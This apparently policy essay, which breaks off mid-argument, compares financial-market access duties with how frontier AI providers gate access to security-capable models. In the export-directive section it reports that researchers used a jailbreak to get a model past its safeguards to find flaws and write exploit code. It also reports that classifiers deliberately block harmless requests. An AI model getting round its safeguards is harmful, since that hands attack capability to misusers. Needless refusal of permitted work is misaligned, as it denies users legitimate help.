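# Fair Access Rules for Frontier AI Models: What Exchange, Market Data and Clearing Regulation Suggests

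## Why exchanges have access duties and why the question arises for AI

An access duty is a legal obligation to serve qualified customers on fair and non-discriminatory terms. Financial law in the United States, the European Union and elsewhere imposes this duty on stock exchanges, sellers of market data and clearing houses, because a firm that cannot use them can hardly compete in finance. Some economists and lawyers now propose similar duties for the companies that run the most capable AI models. *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) lists "equal access rights" among the things regulators may have to secure for users. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) includes non-discrimination and open access in its list of regulatory tools. AI companies only partly resemble these financial businesses,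 and whether the financial rules would work for AI depends on how close the resemblance is.

### How providers sell frontier models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its provider is the company that runs it and decides who may use it; the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The provider first pays to train the model. According to Vipra and Korinek, this cost consists mainly of computing power, data and talent. The provider pays again each time somebody uses the model, because running it to answer a request, called inference, occupies specialised chips until the answer is finished. Providers measure this work in tokens, which are fragments of words.

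Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without permission, but most of the strongest models are closed. Customers reach a closed model by subscribing to an app such as ChatGPT, connecting to the provider's API, or buying access from a cloud company that resells it. Companies use the API to send requests to the model from their own software, and they usually pay by the token. Resale is a large channel. City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up* explains that developers and companies buy Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT models through Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's platforms.

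Anthropic described this business in detail in October 2026, in the prospectus for its stock market listing. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that revenue for the first half of the year was $16.28 billion, about 80% of it from usage-based fees paid by businesses. Serving tokens to customers cost $2.4 billion, or roughly 15 cents for each dollar of revenue. Computing and infrastructure for research and future models cost $9.7 billion, four times as much. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports that the number of businesses spending more than $100,000 a year had reached 11,900, up from 950 in September 2025.

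Vipra and Korinek wrote in 2023 that running a model cost very little once somebody had paid to train it, and that is still true relative to the cost of development. But capacity can run short even for customers willing to pay. Around March 2026 Google limited how much Meta, a very large paying customer, could use its Gemini models, because Meta wanted more computing capacity than Google could supply, according to a Financial Times story relayed in 虎嗅网's *AI大厂进入相互设防阶段* (2026). Providers reserve capacity years ahead (Tully counts $630 billion of such contracts for Anthropic, 70% of it non-cancellable), so a sudden rise in demand forces them to ration. A provider that serves one customer generously at a busy hour may have to serve another slowly or turn it away. An exchange rarely faces this choice, because one more broker's orders cost it little and one more copy of its price feed costs almost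 nothing.

Providers also sell first-party applications that compete with those of customers who build on the API. Narechania and Sitaraman describe AI as a stack of four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. Some firms in the model layer are fully integrated, with their own data, models, API and applications. Others leave the applications to outside developers. A provider that starts selling its own applications becomes a rival of the companies it supplies, and this has been happening. In June 2026, PYMNTS's *Anthropic Vertical Software Rollout Threatens Enterprise AI Builders* described Anthropic's industry-specific tools as a threat to companies that build their own tools on its models. By August, Anthropic had a product that competed with the core functions of one customer, the design company Canva. Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, and Cursor, which makes a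 coding tool, had by then begun to train their own models.

Those cases come from 龙, in *Anthropico和OpenAI会停止向企业出售他们最先进的AI技术吗？*, a Chinese article that draws on reporting by The Information. The article also reports that some investors have warned developers that Anthropic may keep its most advanced technology for its own applications. Competition lawyers call this foreclosure, which means using control over an input to weaken or exclude rivals in a market that depends on it. The article gives two reasons to doubt that Anthropic will do this. API sales bring in billions of dollars, and a market leader that withdrew its API to weaken rivals would invite a large antitrust investigation.

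The providers have the same worry about their own suppliers. 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, citing Reuters, reports that about 47% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 passed through the clouds of Amazon and Google, which kept about 16 cents of each dollar. Both companies also invest in Anthropic, rent it computing capacity and compete with it in selling AI. Anthropic told investors that the cloud companies can see its prices and terms, and that this could influence how they allocate capacity. A provider might therefore owe an access duty to some firms and want its own suppliers to owe it one.

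### What exchanges, market data and clearing houses do

An exchange is a marketplace that matches orders to buy with orders to sell under a set of rules. The orders come from brokers, who trade for clients, and dealers, who trade for themselves. The exchange's computers normally fill the order with the best price first and, at equal prices, the one that arrived first. This trading produces market data (prices, quotes and trades), which the exchange sells as a separate product. A dealer without current data offers stale prices and loses money to traders with better information.

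After a trade, a clearing house stands between buyer and seller and covers the loss if either defaults. Suppose one firm sells shares to another for $1 million and the buyer collapses before paying. The clearing house pays the seller, takes the shares and sells them. If they now fetch only $900,000, it has lost $100,000. It recovers what it can from collateral the buyer had deposited, and any remaining loss falls on the clearing house and, under most rulebooks, its other members. A clearing house must therefore be more selective than an exchange about whom it admits.

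### Four reasons for an access duty

Most businesses may pick their customers. Four features of market infrastructure explain why legislators took much of that freedom away from exchanges and clearing houses.

Traders tend to go where others already trade. Someone with 10,000 shares to sell wants the exchange with the most buyers, and each trader who joins makes it more attractive to the next. A rival exchange with lower fees and faster computers can fail because it opens with no traders. Economists call the ease of finding a counterparty liquidity. *Transparent and non-discriminatory rules* (2017), the European Securities and Markets Authority's guidance on access rules, lists broader access to liquidity among the benefits of trading openly on a venue. The attraction of the busiest exchange is weaker than it once was. The same American shares now trade on more than a dozen exchanges, in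 part because rules link them.

An exchange operator also has its own interest in who gets access. Brokers who own an exchange have a motive to keep other brokers out, and an exchange owned by shareholders may favour an affiliate or the customers who pay it most. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether an exchange refused an applicant on the merits or to protect its owners, affiliates or favoured customers.

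Exclusion from an exchange also does unusual damage because it cuts a firm off from the whole market rather than from one supplier among several. A broker without access cannot get clients the best price, and without clearing it may be unable to complete a trade. It can ask a member to act on its behalf, but the member will charge a fee and is probably a competitor. The Reserve Bank of Australia seems to have had such arrangements in mind, since its *Financial Stability Standards for Central Counterparties Standard 17* defines access to include, in some cases, the rules for indirect participation.

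The last reason is that the operator performs a public function. Fund managers use exchange prices to value savings. In the United States an exchange is also a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-funded body that makes and enforces rules for its members and is supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency. The SEC's *Volume-Based Exchange Transaction Pricing for NMS Stocks*, a proposal about trading fees, notes that this status brings "unique principles and processes that do not apply to other businesses": an exchange must file every proposed rule, including its prices, with the SEC and post its price schedule publicly. An exchange can also fine a broker or expel it from the market. This is close to a licensing power, and legislators seldom let a private body use such a power entirely as it chooses.

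### From members' clubs to listed companies

Exchanges acquired access duties late. The Buttonwood Agreement of 1792, which founded what became the New York Stock Exchange, was meant to set a minimum price and create a closed group. Its signatories, 24 brokers, promised to charge the public a commission of at least a quarter of one percent and to give one another preference in their dealings. For most of its later history, the exchange remained a club owned by its members. A newcomer had to buy a "seat" from a departing member and win the approval of the others.

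The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 required exchanges to register with the SEC, but fixed commissions and limited membership survived for another four decades. The U.S. Congress' *Public Law 94-29* (1975) restricted both. Its stated aims include removing barriers to competition and fostering a national securities market system. The changes remain in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*. From June 4, 1975, an exchange could no longer fix the commissions its members charged, apart from temporary exceptions and any fixed commissions the SEC might approve. It could still cap its membership, but not below the number it had on May 1 of that year, and the SEC gained the power to raise or abolish a cap that burdened competition without good reason.

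Exchanges later passed from broker ownership to shareholder ownership. Stockholm became a shareholder company in 1993, London listed its own shares in 2001, and New York followed in 2006. Brokers who own an exchange profit by keeping other brokers out, but a listed exchange profits from trading volume and so has reason to admit nearly everyone. It is more likely to treat users unfairly through what it charges for data that nobody else can supply and by selling speed to those who can afford it. The access duty remained after ownership changed, but many of the arguments are now about price and speed rather than admission.

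Like a listed exchange, an AI provider earns more when more customers use its service. But it also competes with some of the firms that apply for access, as the old club did.

### The rules today and the question for AI

In the United States, section 6 of the Securities Exchange Act requires an exchange to admit any registered broker or dealer, subject to listed exceptions. The exchange must also allocate reasonable fees equitably and avoid rules that permit unfair discrimination. SEC rules under the Act, chiefly Regulation NMS, extend fair-access requirements to quotes and market data. In the European Union, Article 53 of the MiFID II directive, *Access to a regulated market*, requires membership rules to be transparent, non-discriminatory and based on objective criteria. The directive's companion regulation, MiFIR, gives trading venues and clearing houses (central counterparties, or CCPs)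 rights of access to each other and also covers financial benchmarks. *Non-discriminatory access to a CCP*, from the Spanish regulator CNMV, sets out these rules.

The *Principles for financial market infrastructures*, which two international committees of central banks and securities regulators issued in 2012, are the reference text for clearing and payment systems worldwide. They also cover securities depositories, settlement systems and trade repositories, according to CPSS and IOSCO's *Cover note to final report and two consultative documents* (2012). Principle 18 calls for "objective, risk-based" access requirements, a phrase the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) quotes in its work on digital payments. The Australian version calls for fair and open access, within reasonable limits that reflect the risk each participant brings.

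Conflict of interest is the reason that applies most readily to AI, since providers sell to companies they compete with. Concentration is harder to judge. Vipra and Korinek argue that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, where one firm can serve the market more cheaply than several, and fear that the resulting power will spread into the applications built on top. They attribute this tendency to the fixed cost of development and the advantages of moving first and holding scarce talent and data. AI has no exact counterpart to liquidity, because a model does not answer better merely because a customer's rivals use it too. Leadership has also changed. Vipra and Korinek named OpenAI the clear leader in mid-2023, based on its technology and visits to its chatbot; three years later 龙 described Anthropic as the absolute leader in API sales. The two measures differ,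 but the change fits poorly with a single-firm monopoly and better with a small group of leaders, an outcome Vipra and Korinek also allowed for.

A company that one provider refuses can usually buy from another or run an open-weight model. How much it loses depends on how far the substitutes lag, which may be very little on some tasks. No statute gives providers the public function of regulating others, but they do write rules for their customers, and some of those rules affect competition. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI both forbid customers to use a model's output to develop a competing model, as 虎嗅网 notes. A provider can add such a rule to its terms of service, whereas an American exchange would have to file it with the SEC.

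Safety complicates the comparison further. An exchange can generally assume that another qualified broker will improve the market, but another user of a frontier model might be a criminal looking for help with hacking. In 2026 the US government pressed Anthropic and OpenAI to release some models in stages and to vet customers one by one. Vipra and Korinek, who favour access rights, concede that providers may take better account of such dangers in a concentrated market, since competition can push them to release products sooner and spend less on safety research. Clearing houses come closest to this problem because their access rules already account for the harm a bad participant can do to others, though that harm is financial and collateral can cover it. Which of the four reasons, and which of the rules that grew out of them, carry over to frontier models?

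## How access to frontier models is granted and refused today

Most customers get access to a frontier model by opening an account and paying. During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI added checks for people who want to use their strongest models for advanced security work, and Anthropic did the same for biology. For part of June, the US government also decided who could use some of the leading models at all. A duty to provide access would have to accommodate these restrictions or replace them, and some are far more transparent than others.

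### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview first to trusted partners, organisations chosen to use a model before, or instead of, the general public. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic did not want to sell the model to the public because the same ability helps both people who repair software and people who break into it.

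Eleven outside organisations joined at the launch. They were the cloud companies Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the chipmakers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and Apple, Cisco and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 others, which it did not name in the announcement. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million tokens of output. It also donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

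Maintainers of open-source software could apply to join, but Anthropic published no admission criteria or application process for anyone else. It described the 40 unnamed members only as organisations that build or maintain critical software infrastructure, which must also be true of thousands of organisations it left out. Anthropic admitted Google and Amazon, although both sell rival AI. But a smaller security company that competed with CrowdStrike or Palo Alto Networks had no published way to apply for the same tool.

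In June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. Early that month, Anthropic gave access to about 150 more organisations in more than fifteen countries, according to its product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*. That brought the total to more than 200 companies and governments.

### From invitation to application

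On 6 October Anthropic opened a formal route to access by enlarging an existing scheme for security professionals and publishing detailed entry requirements in its *Cyber Verification Program*. The scheme now has three tiers, and each covers the Mythos models as well as the less capable Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into the top tier.

The lowest tier, Defense Access, covers work such as analysing malware and responding to break-ins. Individuals can apply with a government photo ID, and Anthropic may ask them for a live selfie. Organisations give their registration details and attest to basic security controls, such as replacing their API keys at least every seven days. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

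Red Team Access is for organisations that attack computer systems with the owner's permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. A testing firm can support its application with one recognised credential, such as a professional accreditation or a recent credit in the public catalogue of software flaws. A smaller firm without such a credential needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months. The tier allows 75 users per organisation. Anthropic aims to review applications in two weeks, but high demand has slowed reviews.

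The top tier, Specialized Access, is for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, with a limit of 25 users. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government and sets no deadline for the review.

Much of this resembles exchange membership. The requirements for the lower two tiers are mostly objective, applicants can check them in advance, and small firms have an alternative route, so the accreditation rule does not automatically exclude them. The two differ in how decisions are made. Meeting the requirements does not guarantee approval, and Anthropic does not commit to explaining a refusal. It describes no appeal, although a rejected applicant may apply again after seven days. It also reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

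The rules on resale matter more to competition than those on admission. Approval covers only an organisation's own security work, and a firm that wants to serve customers needs a separate approval for each service or product. Its staff may use Claude on a client's behalf and hand over work they have reviewed. It may also apply to sell a defensive product if customers can neither direct the model nor see its raw output. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own prompts.

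Anthropic sells its own security product, Claude Security. In June, CyberScoop reported that customers had used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The product ran on a publicly available Opus model then, and it now runs on Mythos 5.2. A company that wants to build a competing product on Mythos 5.2 must describe that product to Anthropic and wait for permission. Anthropic may handle these applications fairly, but outsiders cannot check whether it does.

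### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI has a similar system with a less detailed rulebook. It introduced two tiers of access for security work in a post of 10 August, *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue gives approved users OpenAI's general-purpose models with fewer of the filters that block security requests. Daybreak Red adds models OpenAI has trained specifically for security research.

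The tiers differed greatly at launch. OpenAI tested how often its models would carry out advanced requests, such as chaining several flaws into one attack or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the specialised model in the Red tier, completed 95.0% of them. The general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its normal safeguards and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue, so Blue approval made little difference for these requests.

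OpenAI decides whether to grant access based on the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last factor is so broad that two similar firms could get different answers and neither could show that OpenAI had made a mistake. Signing a contract does not guarantee access. Individuals can apply only for Blue, although OpenAI has made some exceptions, and they need a paid plan and a physical security key. Nobody may pass Daybreak access on to customers, and OpenAI refers companies that want to do this to a separate partner programme.

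Access can also depend on location. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region and cannot approve accounts where it is unavailable. A security researcher in one of those regions can still use ChatGPT but cannot qualify for Daybreak, even by meeting all the other conditions.

According to OpenAI's help pages, if an individual's account remains ineligible after verification, support staff cannot override the decision, grant access or give details of the checks behind it. Some users can try again if the system offers another attempt. The policy may once have been stricter, since support staff ruled out both retries and appeals in an earlier reply in the OpenAI forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*. The customer answered that the verification page kept offering another attempt, and that four or five attempts had all failed.

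OpenAI has also acknowledged at least one mistake. After it found a technical fault in its verification process, it removed Daybreak Blue access from the individuals affected, although they had done nothing wrong. It apologised and told them to apply again under the current requirements, without promising that they would get their access back.

### Models that pass some requests to a weaker model

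Anthropic also sells a guarded version of Mythos to the general public under the name Fable. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable works behind classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block requests that look dangerous. In most Claude applications, a weaker model answers the blocked requests. For Fable 5.2, Opus 4.8 answers those about cybersecurity and Opus 5 answers those about biology, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. API customers have to set up this fallback themselves.

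Anthropic's classifiers block many harmless requests by design. The company explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it sets them to catch requests that are probably benign, because a wide safety margin makes it harder for a dangerous request to get through. OpenAI's safeguards can also block a request, slow it down or send it to a fallback model, and some still apply to customers with Daybreak approval.

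The safeguards turn away individual requests rather than customers, and their effect depends on the customer's field. On a test of scientific work by AI agents, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, so the safeguards barely lowered performance there. They affect a company that works on viruses or network security much more. Such a company pays the same price per token as an accounting firm, but an older model answers more of its requests unless it gets approval through one of Anthropic's verification programmes for security and the life sciences.

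Anthropic also normally requires customers using these models to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it can look for misuse, although some customers who were already exempt remain so for now. This requirement may be a greater obstacle than the classifiers for a bank or hospital with strict confidentiality rules.

### The executive order of 2 June

The US government became involved on 2 June, hours after Anthropic announced the expansion of Glasswing. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which the Federal Register published three days later. He told agencies to design a voluntary framework for the early release of models with advanced hacking abilities.

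The process starts with a classified test of those abilities. The director of the National Security Agency, the US electronic intelligence service, then decides which models count as "covered frontier models", as Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains. The developer of such a model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", some of whom the government and the developer choose together. The public may have to wait longer than these partners.

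Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* notes that the order does not define "trusted partners". It also notes that, because the test for whether a model falls within the framework is classified, a developer may have to ask the government about its own model. A company that hopes to become a trusted partner is in a weaker position than the developer, because there is no definition for it to meet.

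The administration insists that participation is voluntary. In a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House stressed that nothing in the order authorises mandatory licensing or approval of AI models before release. It added that it was not "in the business of picking winners and losers". *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026) reports that the White House also denied on social media that it was overseeing AI models.

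The order also created a clearinghouse, known as Gold Eagle, in which the government, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure cooperate to find and repair software flaws. It is unrelated to financial clearing houses. It deals with the flaws that models find and does not decide who may use a model.

### The June directive

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to trusted partners on 9 June. Three days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which notifies a particular company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The department was acting under export control law, which is compulsory and separate from the executive order. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to extend export controls to AI models and to the provision of access to them.

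The licence requirement covered access by any foreign national anywhere, including inside the United States, because export law can treat sharing a technology with a foreigner there as an export. Anthropic's own foreign employees lost access. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including American customers. By Anthropic's account, hundreds of millions of people had been able to use Fable 5.

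Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter contained no specific details of the security concern. The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests to get past a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested other models. Several less capable ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and all eight models it tried could write the same exploit.

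The administration puts more of the blame on Anthropic. Officials said the company had failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised its concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Both accounts could be true, since Anthropic could have judged the flaw's severity correctly and still handled Amazon's report badly.

Amazon's position is still awkward, because it is Anthropic's investor, reseller and competitor. Amazon later helped to review the evidence, and neither account suggests that it meant to harm Anthropic. But a competitor's report led to the withdrawal of two products before any public body had published findings that Anthropic could respond to.

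Anthropic wrote that government officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that this action did not meet that standard.

Members of Congress questioned the legal basis in a letter of 18 June, asking whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the law requires before the government designates an emerging technology for control (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). In July, S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one.

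### A partial return and a limited preview

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to the organisations named in an annex to his letter, and to their foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed offline. For a few days the government therefore ran its own access list, and an organisation outside the annex could get Mythos 5 only if the government added it to the list or, where a licence was sufficient, granted one.

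The same day, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol but did not put it on general sale. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the government had asked for a limited preview, so the company began with a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. No published order required this. OpenAI agreed but wrote that such a process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them.

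Quartz (2026) called the result "a government-curated access list" and noted that it went beyond the voluntary framework. OpenAI's wording leaves unclear whether officials chose the partners or only learned their names. A rejected customer would need to know this to decide whether to complain to the company or to a government department. The public release followed in July.

The Commerce Department lifted its controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to some US organisations and was still working with the government on access for the other Glasswing members, including those abroad.

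The controls ended after Anthropic made commitments. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that the company agreed to detect and address security risks proactively. Anthropic itself lists more commitments. It promised the government expanded early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing capacity for joint research. It also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests.

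The executive order is voluntary, but it would be misleading to describe what happened in June that way. A developer that has watched the government shut down a competitor's product with a single letter will think hard before declining a request for a preview.

### The unpublished framework

Agencies had until 1 August to design the framework, but the government has not published it. In September, there was confusion over which organisations were on the list of trusted partners, and a coalition wrote a letter asking for the framework to be published.

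Secrecy is easy to justify for tests of hacking ability, which could show attackers what to look for, and for lists of partners, which might point them to attractive targets. These reasons don't explain why the criteria for becoming a partner should be secret. Anthropic publishes its requirements for access to very similar capabilities, including details such as the minimum age of a small firm's business registration.

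### Terms of access in December 2026

Anthropic has widened access to its Mythos models since April. The product page for Mythos 5.2 still refers to vetted organisations, but the rules of the verification programme also admit individuals to the lowest tier. An independent researcher with an ordinary paid subscription can now apply for a class of model that Anthropic first reserved for a few dozen institutions. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of the price of Mythos Preview. Fable 5.2 costs the same, so approved customers pay no premium for the less restricted version. Anthropic also offers $35 million in credits to organisations that help secure open-source software, as it announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

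To get fewer refusals, users need a higher level of approval for OpenAI's newest general model than for some of its predecessors. Daybreak Blue users get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but they get fewer from GPT-6.2 Astra only if their organisation also has Red approval. GPT-6 Cyber, the newest specialised model, requires Red approval and then a separate approval. Google's newest model, Gemini 4, is also on general release.

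The table sets out how each gate works for a customer whom it stops.

| Gate | Who decides | Are criteria public? | Are reasons given? | Is there an appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing, April to October 2026 | Anthropic | No, only a general description of members | No commitment to give any | None described |
| Cyber Verification Program | Anthropic, with the US government for the top tier | Yes, in detail, but meeting them does not guarantee approval | No commitment to give any | None described; new application after seven days |
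| Daybreak Blue and Red | OpenAI | Partly: technical requirements and broad factors | Not for failed individual verification | Support cannot override a decision; some users may retry |
| Safeguards on individual requests | Automated classifiers that the provider sets | In outline | Usually a notice that a safeguard has acted | None for Fable requests, but users can apply for verification; Daybreak users can contact OpenAI's support |
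| Commerce directive, 12 June | Commerce Department | No | National security, without specifics | Anthropic negotiated with the government |
| Mythos 5 access list, 26 June | Commerce Department | No | None published | None described |
| GPT-5.6 preview, June to July | OpenAI, at the government's request; the government's exact role is unclear | No | None published | None described |
| Framework under the executive order | The National Security Agency decides which models it covers; developers and the government choose partners | No | Not public | Not public |

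## When a supplier is large enough to owe an access duty

An access duty can arise in three ways. A statute can attach it to a legal status, such as being a registered exchange. A regulator can set a threshold, such as a share of trading. Or a court can order a supplier to deal with a particular customer it has refused. Duties that reach small suppliers tend to be light, mostly requiring written standards and records. Courts almost never impose the much heavier duty to supply a rival. Frontier providers would meet most low thresholds, but under current case law they would probably win if a rejected customer sued.

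### Status: the registered exchange

An American stock exchange owes fair access from the day it registers. An exchange with a tenth of one percent of trading has the same duty as the New York Stock Exchange, so a rejected broker can complain without first defining a market or proving the exchange's share of it.

Exchange status, which carries an access duty, depends partly on a trading system's power over its customers. SEC staff explain in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Rule 301(b)(5) under Regulation ATS* (2020) that a trading system can avoid registering as an exchange only if it sets no rules for subscribers beyond their trading on the system and disciplines them only by shutting them out. AI providers go past that limit when they ban customers from training rival models, because the ban restricts what customers do on their own computers with output they have paid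 for. On this measure a provider looks more like an exchange than like a lightly regulated trading system. But no statute gives frontier providers a status that carries an access duty. Such a statute would have to define frontier providers, and a definition based on revenue or training cost would itself be a threshold.

Narechania and Sitaraman come closest to proposing a legal status that carries an access duty. They argue that models and their APIs could come under the American law of networks, platforms and utilities, which covers whole industries that tend towards monopoly or oligopoly. A utility normally has to accept all comers, publish its prices and charge everyone those prices. Sometimes a regulator sets the prices. Narechania and Sitaraman want rules in place before harm occurs, because antitrust cases may come too late. They reject the objection that AI changes too fast to regulate,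 arguing that the models change but the industry's structure is fairly stable. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic still lead the industry, as they did in 2023.

Narechania and Sitaraman would prefer a ban, where it is available, rather than an access duty. The Hepburn Act of 1906 barred American railways from carrying most goods produced by companies they owned, so that they had no reason to favour their own freight. A breach of such a ban is easier to prove than unequal treatment, which requires a regulator to audit the supplier or wait for complaints from customers who may be afraid to make them.

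Vipra and Korinek would confine utility-style regulation to the most capable models. They expect intense competition behind the frontier and see less need for competition policy there. Limiting a status-based duty in this way would be awkward, because a company would acquire the status when it released a leading model and lose it when others caught up, perhaps a few months later. Somebody would also have to keep declaring which models were at the frontier.

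### Threshold: Regulation ATS

Alternative trading systems match buyers with sellers much as exchanges do, but are exempt from registering as exchanges. Small systems may choose their subscribers freely. Under Rule 301(b)(5) of the SEC's Regulation ATS, a system must provide fair access to trading in a stock once it has handled at least 5% of that stock's average daily volume in four of the preceding six months.

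In an example from the SEC staff, a system that passes 5% of a stock's volume in January, February, April and June owes the duty in July. If it falls short in July, it has passed 5% in only three of the last six months, so the duty lapses in August. The SEC set the threshold at 20% when it adopted the regulation in 1998 and later lowered it. A neighbouring paragraph of the rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2007), applies the same 5% test to a separate duty for systems that display orders.

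The duty is modest. The system must write down its standards for access, apply them without unfair discrimination, keep records, and report to the SEC whom it admitted, refused or limited. It may still reject applicants, for instance for having too little capital or a bad disciplinary record. It may offer a service to only one class of subscriber if it has reasonable written standards for doing so. A 5% threshold would be hard to defend if crossing it obliged the system to serve everyone at a regulated price.

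Two details of the rule for shares would carry over well to AI. The duty applies stock by stock, so a system that passes 5% in fifteen stocks owes fair access only in those fifteen. A provider could likewise owe a duty for models that find software flaws, where few companies compete, and none for models that summarise documents. The rule also exempts systems that only match customers' hidden orders with each other at prices set elsewhere, unless the operator trades against its customers for its own account. In AI, the same distinction would separate a company that only sells an API from one that also sells products built on its own models.

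Measuring a supplier's market share is the harder part. American stock trades go onto a public record, so everyone can calculate shares from the same total. Nobody compiles such a total for AI, and a supplier's share would depend on the unit used. The SEC counts the number of shares traded rather than their dollar value. For AI, counting tokens would give cheap models a larger share than counting revenue would, and it would miss open-weight models that companies run on their own machines.

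The available estimates are rough. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) puts Anthropic's share of business use through APIs at 32%, OpenAI's at 25% and Google's at 20%. These numbers match a survey published in mid-2025 by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, so they were probably out of date when the paper appeared in April 2026. Anthropic's count of large customers has since multiplied. Taken at face value, the estimates put all three companies far above 5%, but Google would only just reach the SEC's original 20% threshold and none would reach half. Among AI programming tools, however, the paper puts the share of Anthropic's Claude Code at 54%. That is a share of applications rather than models, but it would worry a rival toolmaker that buys Claude through the API.

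### Besanson's four criteria

Besanson, an economist at Universidad Torcuato Di Tella in Argentina, proposes a more elaborate threshold. A regulator would designate a provider when four conditions hold together, each scored from 0 to 1:

- Dependence above 0.5, where the score is the share of an application's quality that comes from the model rather than from the developer's own work.
- Vertical integration above 0.5, meaning that the provider competes with its API customers across several kinds of product.
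- Demonstrated discrimination. The provider serves its own products better than its customers' by more than 0.1, or it restricts a stronger model without adequate transparency and the restriction scores above 0.2.
- Switching costs above 0.5.

The restriction score is the restricted model's lead over the best public model, multiplied by the share of paying customers who cannot use the restricted model. If a provider excludes nearly all of them, the score depends almost entirely on the lead, and a lead below 0.2 never counts.

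| Criterion (cut-off) | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic, coding tools | Anthropic, restricted security models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence (0.5) | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.75 | about 1.00 |
| Vertical integration (0.5) | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Discrimination (0.1 for service, 0.2 for restriction) | 0.27, predicted | 0.20, predicted | not measured | 0.24 to 0.38 |
| Switching costs (0.5) | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.55 | none given |
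| Besanson's verdict | Designate | Designate | Monitor | Conditional; review at each release |

Besanson describes the scores as interpretive inputs and does not claim to have estimated them statistically. Even so, the verdicts don't fully follow from them. The third criterion requires a measured difference in service, but the figures for Google and OpenAI are predictions from a mathematical model of what such companies would find profitable. On the evidence in the paper, neither company has met it. Anthropic's coding business supposedly meets three criteria and lacks only a measurement, but its integration score is exactly 0.5 and the threshold requires a score above 0.5.

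The design of these criteria is a bigger problem than the arithmetic, because a provider owes no duty to avoid discriminating until it has already discriminated. By contrast, a trading system that crosses 5% must write down its standards at the outset, and a rejected subscriber can later use them to show that it was treated unfairly.

### Case by case: Trinko and Bronner

Where no statute applies, a rejected customer can turn to competition law. Under the essential-facilities doctrine, a monopolist that controls something its rivals need and cannot reasonably duplicate may have to share it. American lower courts developed the doctrine, but the Supreme Court has never endorsed it.

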